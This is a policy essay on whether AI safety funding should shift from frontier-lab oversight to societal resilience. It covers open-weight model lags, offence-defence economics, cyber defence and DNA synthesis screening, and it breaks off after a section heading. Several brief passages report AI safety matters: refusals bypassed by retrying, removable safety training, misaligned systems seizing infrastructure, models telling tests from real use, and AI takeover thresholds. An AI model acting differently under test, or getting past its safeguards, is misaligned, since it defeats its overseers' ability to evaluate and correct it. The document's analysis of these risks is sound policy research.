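# Moving AI Safety Funding from Frontier-Lab Governance to Societal Resilience

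## What AI safety money buys, and what changes when capability spreads

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. That harm can come from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a system to hurt others, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers or designing a pathogen. It can also come from loss of control, where a system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Charities, governments and AI companies all pay for this work. Much of the charitable and public money has gone towards safer practices and products at a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Some researchers and funders now want a larger share to go towards protecting society from whatever models exist, whoever built them.

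### Four kinds of spending

Technical safety research looks for ways to make models behave as their developers intend. A typical project trains a model to refuse dangerous requests or tries to remove what the model has learned about virology.

Frontier-lab oversight covers the evaluations, audits, laws, security rules and release decisions aimed at frontier developers and their models. The British government funds this oversight through its AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports one such evaluation, in which staff had leading models attack simulated computer networks.

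Field-building pays for people and institutions. Examples include a stipend for a physics graduate to spend six months under an experienced safety researcher and a grant to start an auditing organisation.

Resilience measures strengthen the things that AI models might be used to damage, without changing the models themselves. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two US government research agencies, DARPA (defence) and ARPA-H (health), which invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattack because they expected AI tools that find software vulnerabilities to spread.

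Public funding records rarely separate these four. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit arm of the developer OpenAI, runs a programme called AI Resilience. In a 2026 post, *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba put the grants it was then finalising at more than $130 million. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Work on pandemics and cyber defence is resilience in the sense above. The model-safety grants mix technical research with independent evaluation, and studies of young people have little to do with catastrophic risk. Zaremba gives no breakdown, so the $130 million is an upper limit on what those grants add to resilience, and the true figure may be much lower. Budgets like AISI's are also hard to divide, because the institute does safety research as well as testing models, and cyber defenders can use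 its test results.

### Why oversight began with a few companies

Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which means buying or renting many specialised chips. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in compute alone, and the compute used to train the largest models had by then been doubling about every six months for a decade. Few organisations could afford to keep up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that if dangerous capabilities appear only at high levels of performance, the companies that spend the most on compute will probably encounter them first. A government that watches those few companies can require tests, monitor large-scale use and step in quickly when a model causes harm. They conclude that such oversight helps with the most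 severe risks "at least for a time".

The qualification matters because the number of capable developers grows. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability therefore covers more and smaller developers each year, and may eventually cover private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues think is both impractical and undesirable. Regulators could instead apply the rule only to the current leaders. That would keep the number of regulated developers small, but the rule would no longer cover older capabilities that are still dangerous.

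### Three routes by which a capability spreads

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from its first developer to many developers and users. The most direct route is the release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download. With a closed model, which customers reach only through the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor requests, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for a copy that someone has downloaded. The downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training cheaply. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI needed only a few repeat attempts to get past the refusal. Running open-weight models does not always require a data centre either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight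 models*, a running list of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

A capability also spreads when it gets cheaper, because more people can afford to train or run a model that has it. The remaining route is algorithmic progress, where better methods reach the same result with less compute. These two routes overlap because better algorithms, like better chips, make training cheaper. Adding an estimate of algorithmic progress to an estimate of falling training costs therefore counts the algorithmic gains twice.

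Pilz and colleagues collected several estimates, which differ a good deal. The last column below shows each one converted to a yearly rate.

| Measure | Period | Reported change | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy | 2017–2021 | from over $1,000 to $5 | about 3.8-fold |
| Cost of training a model to GPT-3's level | 2020–2022 | tenfold fall, by one company's own claim | about 3.2-fold |
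| Compute per dollar from AI chips | 2006–2021 | doubling about every two years | about 1.4-fold |
| Compute needed for a fixed image-classification score, earlier estimate | 2012–2019 | 97.7% fall | about 1.7-fold |
| Compute needed for a fixed image-classification score, later estimate | 2012–2022 | halving every nine months | about 2.5-fold |

The difference between the two estimates of algorithmic progress becomes large when compounded. Over ten years, the slower rate cuts the compute needed roughly 220-fold, and the faster one roughly 10,000-fold. All the figures in the table predate 2023, and most concern image classifiers. They establish that costs fall fast, but they are a poor basis for estimating when a small group could train a 2026 frontier model.

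AISI has newer figures on the price of using a model, as opposed to training one. It compared open-weight models with closed ones of similar cyber ability released four or five months earlier, on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. In the other pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The price of similar work fell about 2.5-fold in one pair and about 45-fold in the other, which is a reason to distrust any single rate of price decline. These figures are based on advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, and the actual cost of running them may differ.

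### Spreading without catching up

It is tempting to read falling costs as a sign that everyone else is closing in on the leaders. That does not follow, and a small model shows why. Pilz and colleagues write the performance *p* that a developer gets from an investment of *i* dollars as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations (it improves as chips get cheaper) and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance (it improves with better algorithms). Borrowing a distinction that Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had drawn for training data, they separate two results of such improvements. Under the access effect, a given performance costs less. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance.

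Suppose training a model costs a quarter of what it did a year ago. A company with $10 million can now train a model that used to cost $40 million, and if a dangerous capability appears at the $40 million level, that company now has it. Meanwhile, a company with $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $4 billion, so the leader is still well ahead even though the dangerous capability has spread. In practice, leaders have also raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their technical advances to themselves, which widens the gap. Followers do catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room for any program to be much better than the others.

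Recent Chinese models fit this picture. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested another open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, together. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin. Its safeguards did not block the development of exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. The release therefore gave would-be attackers some help, even though stronger closed models existed.

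### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first performed as well as today's best open-weight model. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026), writing for Epoch AI, put the average lag at four months from January to May 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To meet that standard, the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of recalculations from resampled test results. When they instead required its best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The difference in scores on any given day averaged 8 index points (90% confidence interval of 7 to 11), about the distance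 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Edwards and Emberson give two reasons this may still understate the gap. Companies do not always release their best closed models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, moved 60% of the weight in its main index to private questions or hidden answers, and also gave practical tasks more weight. The gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The 12-point figure understates the gap at the time, because it counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight although its weights came out only the following week.

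General indexes average over many skills, most of them harmless. AISI measured cyber skills alone and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together without help. In one, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there are fewer of them and they include no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

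Estimates differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's figure for most of 2025 was six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months, the average for January 2023 to October 2025, to four. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry scored the newer GLM-5.3 on a cyber version of Epoch's index and found that it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

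The latest count, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026), uses yet another index and puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and the best American one 177 days behind. Some of the lag depends on the date of the count. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and its lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) suggests the gap could widen to up to nine months for Chinese models, as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make it harder to train rival models on their models' output. The article explains these pressures but not the basis for the nine-month figure.

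The published figures put the lag at roughly three to seven months, with the longer end more plausible for cyber skills. Defenders can use this period, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. But the figures all measure past lags. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. None of the figures measures help with biological weapons, where a lag of a few months might matter most.

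### Resilience and adaptation

Road safety is the standard comparison for what a society can do about a technology it has decided not to stop. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Bernardi and colleagues, points out that road deaths began to fall from around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. Manufacturers added seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags, governments enforced speed limits, and drink-driving became less acceptable.

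Bernardi and colleagues call this kind of response adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. The definition treats as fixed which capabilities exist and who has them. They use the term "capability-modifying intervention" for anything that changes either of these, such as training a model to refuse requests or limiting who may use it. Most frontier-lab oversight falls into this second category. Resilience is a broader term for society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks.

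"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" sorts adaptation measures by where they interrupt the path from an AI system to the harm it causes. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails that trick a defence company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and contact details off the internet (avoidance). If the emails arrive anyway, training, warning tools and tight limits on who can open sensitive files make them less likely to succeed (defence). If the thief gets in, false documents planted among the real ones reduce what the stolen files are worth to a foreign buyer (remedy). None of these steps requires knowing which model wrote the emails or having influence over the company that trained it.

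## The argument for funding resilience, and the objections to it

The argument for moving money towards resilience has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous AI capabilities will spread from the companies that first develop them to many other developers and users.
2. Oversight of a few frontier developers cannot control a capability that has already spread.
3. Defences outside the AI companies can reduce the harm that people do with it.
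4. Those defences are short of money at the margin, meaning that the next dollar spent on them would avert more harm than the next dollar spent on oversight.
5. Funders should therefore move some money from oversight to resilience.

People who have made this case argue mainly for the first three premises. They say much less about the fourth, although the conclusion depends on it.

### Four versions of the argument

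Besides the growing number of developers, Bernardi and colleagues give two reasons for not relying only on controls over models. Controls can fail even before a developer publishes weights, because users find prompts that get past safeguards, and models sometimes leak. Meta's Llama leaked online one week after the company made it available to researchers on request. Controls also block good uses. Removing virology knowledge from a model might hinder a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists who work on disease.

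The framework of avoidance, defence and remedy applies to large attacks as well as phishing emails. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid. International agreements that make attackers easier to trace and prosecute might deter the group from trying. If it does try, grid operators have a better chance of keeping it out when they have used AI to find and patch the same flaws and share warnings with one another. If the power goes off anyway, hospitals can switch to backup generators while engineers follow a restart plan they have practised.

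Bernardi and colleagues offer such examples to help people think of measures, and make no claim about how likely the attack is or how well the measures would work. They call adaptation a complement to controls on models, and several of their recommendations are forms of frontier-lab oversight, including testing before release and staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model step by step. They ask governments and philanthropists to fund adaptation adequately but do not say where the money should come from. In a footnote, they mention an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, but that doesn't show what share would be right for AI.

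In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner rejects a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerously misusable AI away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the leading systems are at the time, which a government can track because they need enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid. The computing power needed for that ability keeps falling after it first appears, often from a world-class cluster to a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot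 of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner's alternative is to lengthen and use the adaptation buffer, the time between when people learn that a misusable capability is coming and when it becomes widespread. Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread, for instance by keeping new frontier models closed for a while. They can also learn of the danger sooner, through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Society would use the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive software on the best models, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner calls these ideas sketches because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

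She does not apply the argument to tracking the frontier, where she finds export controls on chips much more realistic. She also does not apply it to loss of control, because people have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Even for misuse, she says the buffer may be too short, or critical infrastructure too hard to overhaul, to avoid catastrophic attacks.

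Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they advise policymakers to reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, so a rule inside the model will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and limits on access work no matter who or what wrote the message. They also think that restrictions concentrate risk. If a few closed models supply everyone, one flaw exposes every product built on them, and one theft or leak defeats the policy.

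Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. They think most of the measures, including protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government and setting up early-warning systems, would help however AI develops. The exception is a group that includes open model releases and wide access to AI for defence. They admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one ever arose, and recommend pursuing them cautiously. They also support transparency requirements for developers and protection for whistleblowers, and accept that training models to refuse requests makes misuse somewhat harder for casual criminals.

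Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, makes the case to donors for funding resilience in *Building global resilience to AI risks*. It compares AI safety to fire safety, where a building needs smoke alarms and an evacuation plan as well as rules that prevent fires. Prevention is meant to stop anyone from deploying a dangerous AI system, response to stop a deployed system from gaining power across the world, and resilience to stop a global catastrophe from destroying humanity's long-term prospects. Founders Pledge thinks a large share of AI safety funding has gone to prevention. It wants more for measures that raise the "takeover threshold", the level of capability at which an AI system could disempower humanity. Its examples include reliable ways to shut systems down, training key officials to resist blackmail, and keeping advanced AI out of nuclear weapons control.

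Founders Pledge argues that resilience backs up the other layers of defense, helps against several threats at once, attracts few other funders, and will probably prove easier than prevention while companies and states race each other. It gives no figures for the last two points, which are the ones that bear on where additional money should go. It also says that resilience is not its only strategy. Its own grant in this area gives $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for research on how the American government could detect and respond to advanced AI threats. Part of that research concerns public visibility into frontier development, which is closer to oversight than to resilience.

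These authors would fund different things. Toner wants defences against people who misuse AI. Founders Pledge worries mainly about AI systems that act against people, and some of its proposals, such as shutdown mechanisms, would need AI developers' help. Only Narayanan and Kapoor treat limits on access to powerful models as harmful in themselves. A donor who accepts any of these arguments has a reason to fund resilience, but not yet a reason to take the money from oversight.

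### What oversight can still do

The evidence for the first premise is good. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and nobody can recall them once they are released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models. Five of the ten most downloaded of these in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose systems less than a year old. Access to a model does not by itself give every user the power to do harm, since a would-be bioterrorist also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A would-be cyberattacker needs much less besides the model.

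The second premise is true if "control" means taking a capability back. Oversight can still affect when the capability spreads and how early defenders hear about it, which are Toner's two ways of lengthening the buffer. Suppose hospitals need twelve months to replace a vulnerable system and the buffer lasts six. More money for the hospitals might cut the replacement time to nine months, and a later release might extend the buffer to nine. Either change alone would leave the hospitals exposed for three months, but both together would close the gap. In a case like this, cutting oversight to pay for resilience could leave hospitals no safer.

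Estimates of how much time oversight can gain differ. Kapoor and Narayanan put it at a few months at most in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They argue that gaining more would require a government to restrict open-weight models, then public access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. But they regard testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders more time if governments did it well. Their view here is close to that of Toner, who favours delays of limited length. The disagreement with Hendrycks and his co-authors is over permanent restriction, and few of the programmes that funders call oversight attempt that.

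### How the offence-defence balance changes with investment

Whether defences can reduce the harm depends partly on the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the idea a mathematical form. They write the attacker's expected success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of what the attacker invests, *A*, and what the defender invests, *D*. They then choose a level of success, *S*\*, and measure the balance as

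*R*(*D*) = *D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*\*}

The denominator is the least the attacker can spend to reach that level. If a defender spends $1 million and an attacker needs $3 million, *R* is one-third. If the defender spends $10 million and the attacker needs $20 million, *R* rises to one-half, and attacking has become cheaper relative to defending. Some earlier definitions treated the ratio as fixed, but Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how it changes as spending grows.

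Garfinkel and Dafoe find that for ground invasions and for cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws, growth in both sides' spending helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Half a border wall does little for a country because invaders can walk round the end, so the second half is worth far more than the first. Similarly, the Maginot Line, France's chain of border forts, did not cover the Belgian frontier in 1940, partly because of cost, and the German plan exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

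The same thing happens with software flaws. In a hypothetical program with 20 flaws, an attacker and a defender each have the same probability of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws the attacker can use | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
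|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% |

When both sides get better tools for finding flaws, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them. Further improvements help the defender, but slowly. The defender is no safer when both sides find 90% of the flaws than when both find 10%. In an article for War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the end of this process, when the defender has found every flaw and the attacker has none left to use. The table shows how close to complete the defender's search must be before it provides much protection.

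It also shows that keeping attackers a few months behind adds little once a defender finds nearly all the flaws, though the attacker's tools matter a great deal when the defender's coverage is poor. If the defender has a stronger model and finds 99% of the flaws while the attacker finds 90%, the attacker's chance of success is about 17%. If the attacker catches up to 99%, that chance rises only to 18%. When coverage is that good, the money does more good extending it to other defenders.

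History gives some support to the optimistic end of the curve. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, yet defenders became their main users. Defenders know their own systems better than attackers do, and when both sides use the same tool they tend to find the same flaws. Defenders fared worse earlier, when internet worms were spreading and 15-year-olds could for a time take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

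Longer historical comparisons are less helpful. In one essay, Tabarrok takes comfort from the lack of any long-run trend in the rate of deaths in conflict. O'Keefe objects in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict do not measure the offence-defence balance. An unresisted invasion, for instance, may kill few people even though offence has a huge advantage. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and denies that technologies have an inherent offence-defence balance. Anti-missile systems, for example, are defensive but can make a nuclear stand-off less stable. The post makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology, where it describes some defensive projects as very promising if their backers pay enough attention to scale and institutions.

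### Defenders who do not keep up

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result applies when both sides invest, but Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many defenders do not. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Such firms, which they call trailing-edge organisations, usually spend more only after an attack. This risk has been tolerable until now because skilled hackers are scarce and most firms are not worth their time. If AI makes attacks much cheaper, many of those firms will become worth attacking.

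Murphy and Stone add that defenders cannot search for flaws once and stop, because real software keeps changing. New features, vendors' code changes, new employees and even security fixes can all create openings for an attacker. According to *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers also adapt to defences in real time, while defenders have to turn each discovery into a change that will not interrupt service or break other systems. The search for flaws may therefore be nearly complete long before the repairs are.

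*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats finding flaws and repairing damage as separate purchases, a distinction that matters for what a funder should buy. In a Stackelberg game, one side (here the defender) commits first and the other responds. An attacker who puts in effort *a* finds a given flaw at rate *ra*, where *r* is the rate per unit of effort. The defender finds it at rate *m*, so the attacker finds it first with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). If the attacker gets in, the defender repairs the system at rate *μ*, so the attacker stays in for an average time of 1/*μ*.

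If the attacker and defender discover flaws at equal rates, the attacker breaks in half the time. With the attacker's effort fixed, doubling the defender's discovery rate *m* cuts the chance of a break-in to one-third. Doubling the repair rate *μ* doesn't change that chance but halves the time the attacker stays in. Faster repair is therefore better when damage builds up by the hour, as when a hospital loses access to its records, because it cuts the expected damage by half, while faster discovery cuts it by a third. When a thief can copy secrets in minutes, repair comes too late, and the money should go to finding the flaw first.

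The third premise therefore holds for cyber defence, provided that the money reaches poorly defended organisations and pays for repairs. Another research programme for already well-defended companies would do less.

### Why biology is harder

Some attacks may favour the attacker however much the defender spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern requires the defender to cover nearly every point of attack, which they doubt is possible in missile defence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, cite one study's assessment that biology currently favours offence and that AI may increase that advantage.

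A company can write one software patch and copy it to a million machines overnight, but nobody can do the same for human bodies. Researchers have to develop a vaccine against a particular pathogen or family of pathogens, while the attacker chooses which pathogen to release and when. Factories then have to make the vaccine, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time, and some will refuse.

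Defenders can still act outside the body. A terrorist has to get hold of genetic material and equipment before infecting anyone, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want checks at the point of purchase. After a release, masks and other protective equipment can reduce transmission before anyone has identified the pathogen, and Toner would also fund vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed and less deadly if it does, but they don't remove the vulnerability permanently, as a software fix might.

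Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, will also work when AI is involved. They may still work less well than before, because a model that helped a terrorist disguise an order, or replaced some of the practical skill an attack requires, would weaken the barriers these defences rely on. A funder who thinks biology favours offence should pay for defences that work whatever the pathogen, and place more value on delaying the spread of biological capabilities. The premise that supports shifting money to cyber defence gives much less support for shifting it to biosecurity.

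### Systems that act against their users

Resilience may not stop a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Toner accepts this and leaves such systems out of her argument. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree because they think the main defences against misalignment are also outside the model. In their view, a misaligned system would need to break into computers or seize infrastructure to cause a catastrophe, just as a human attacker would, and well-defended targets would resist both. They also expect organisations to give a system important powers only after it has behaved well in less important roles.

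The first of these points is sound but limited. Manual backup controls make a water plant safer against any intruder, but a system could also act through routes that protecting the plant doesn't block, such as the computers of the company that trained it or the decisions of people who have come to trust it. The point about trial periods is weaker, since it depends on systems behaving the same way in a trial as they do later. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

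The case for resilience therefore depends largely on how far ahead of society's defences such a system would be. If it were only somewhat better than human attackers, hardened infrastructure would help and might give people time to shut it down. If it were far better, the defences might delay it very little, and the work that mattered would be making it safe before it ran. Founders Pledge's idea of raising the takeover threshold makes sense in the first case, but Founders Pledge does not estimate how much any measure would raise it. A donor who worries mostly about the second case therefore has no reason here to move money out of oversight or technical research.

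### Poorer countries and careless releases

Even if rich countries prepare well, other countries will remain unprepared. Bernardi and colleagues say adaptation requires public awareness, money, technical staff and institutions that can act together. Many governments lack several of these, and building them takes longer than an open-weight model takes to reach another country. A power company with few engineers may need weeks to recover from an attack, while a larger one would need a day.

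Some defences protect people across borders. A fix to widely used open-source software protects every country that installs it, and a gene-synthesis company that screens its orders protects people who live far from its customers. Hospitals, laboratories and emergency services, however, have to be provided locally. The objection is a reason for funders to favour defences that work across borders and to pay for some local ones abroad, where a dollar also buys more staff time. Donors in rich countries also have a selfish reason to fund biosecurity abroad, since an outbreak that a poor country misses can reach them within days.

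Developers may also treat society's resilience as permission to release dangerous models. This worry has some basis, because developers gain commercially from releasing sooner, and Bernardi and colleagues list safer open release among the benefits of adaptation. Releasing a model on the promise of future resilience could do real damage, because the defences might arrive years later or never.

Özcan and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this. They want developers to release the weights of an advanced model only when they have credible evidence that its risks are manageable, and they want investment in public preparedness alongside. Under such a rule, a defence would count towards a release decision only once someone had built and tested it, and only in the places where it works. A developer could not, for example, cite defences in American hospitals as evidence that a model was safe for the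 rest of the world. But enforcing such a rule on developers would require oversight.

### What evidence there is that resilience measures work

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, and find little concrete evidence that most measures work in an AI context. The measures they list for cyberattacks include two-factor authentication, isolating infected parts of a network, restoring systems from offline backups and reporting incidents so that others can learn from them. All of their examples come from responses to threats that did not involve AI. They consider procedures for responding to cyber incidents fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content still immature.

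This should worry a funder more for some measures than for others. An offline backup restores a hospital's files whether a person or a model wrote the program that locked them, so decades of experience with backups still apply. Past experience is a weaker guide to how well a program will detect AI-written text, because each new model changes what the program has to detect. Evidence about rare disasters will always be thin. If no AI-assisted pandemic occurs, it could be because screening worked or because nobody tried to cause one.

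Testing measures one at a time can also miss how they fail together. Bengio and colleagues recall that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital with excellent cyber defences may still have to close if an attack disables its undefended water supplier.

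Researchers have begun work on better measures. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining an outcome, such as how well a society copes with a forecast shock, then identifying the capacities that produce it and choosing measurable indicators. An index built this way could show where a country is weak, but showing that a grant had made the country safer would take a trial, an exercise or a comparison with places that did not get the money. Bernardi and colleagues include measuring effectiveness in the last step of their adaptation cycle, so a funder who follows them should pay for that measurement from the start.

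Oversight does not have a much better record. The same report says that testing models before release has become harder, and that most of what developers do to manage risk is voluntary. Weak evidence for resilience is a reason to start with well-tested measures and to pay for trials of the others. It is a reason to prefer oversight only if the evidence for oversight is stronger.

### Whether the next dollar does more

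The fourth premise has the least support. Its supporters usually point to how little money resilience receives. Bengio and colleagues list $50 million from OpenAI, $10 million from Anthropic, a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, and seed grants from AISI totalling up to £4 million. They compare these sums with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. Even these small sums overstate spending on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's money was for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects, OpenAI's was for AI literacy and economic opportunity, and the joint fund paid for work such as watermarking AI-generated media. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is far larger, but resilience is only one of the causes it covers.

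Funders choosing between resilience and oversight need to know what each already receives and what more money would achieve, so investment in AI is the wrong comparison. Cyber defence as a whole is not short of money. Murphy and Stone cite a forecast of $213 billion in worldwide spending for 2025. A philanthropic grant of $10 million would add very little to that total, but it might do a great deal for groups that the spending does not reach, such as small water companies or the unpaid volunteers who maintain widely used software.

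Economic theory gives some reason to expect underinvestment. A firm that improves its security also protects its customers and suppliers but pays the whole bill, so it will tend to spend less than society would want. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about resilience in general. Coordination may also be an obstacle. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the American government's poor record on resilience partly to the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress must pass laws and provide funds, agencies must work together, and thousands of local organisations must act on their advice. Restricting a few AI companies requires cooperation from far fewer people. Where coordination is the obstacle, more grants for equipment will achieve little, and funding coordinators may achieve more.

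Narayanan and Kapoor would not settle the question by calculation, because they think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, under many different assumptions about AI. Many resilience measures meet that standard, since backups and disease surveillance are useful even if AI never causes a disaster. But so do some forms of oversight, including the transparency rules they support. A funder could use their approach to rule out a bad grant, but would need figures on particular programmes to decide whether one more dollar should go to a water company or a model evaluator.

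## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA or RNA to order can check each order and the customer's identity before shipping. This is called synthesis screening, and it is one of the few biological defences that can work before anyone falls ill. Governments are now making parts of it compulsory, so a funder needs to know how well it works and how much of it will still need charitable funding.

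### Why free advice does not remove the checkpoint

Official stocks of smallpox virus exist at only two guarded sites, one in the United States and one in Russia, but its genome is freely available online (Stewart, *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*). In 2017 scientists used synthetic DNA to recreate horsepox, a close relative of smallpox. An AI model can explain virology, but someone who wants to build a virus from its sequence still needs physical DNA, and the usual way to get it is to order it from a company.

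*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the American think tank IFP, argues for screening DNA orders. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity work, wrote the guide. With research partners, they compared more than 200 other points at which someone might interrupt a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Most laboratory supplies are easy to replace and reveal little about the buyer's purpose, whereas a DNA order reveals both the sequence and the customer. There are also fairly few sellers, with roughly 200 companies worldwide making gene-length DNA.

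Price is no longer much of a barrier. Microbiologists spent $300,000 building poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and IFP estimates that the same genetic material costs under $1,000 today. Screening does not stop a person who already has a live pathogen.

### How much AI adds to the threat

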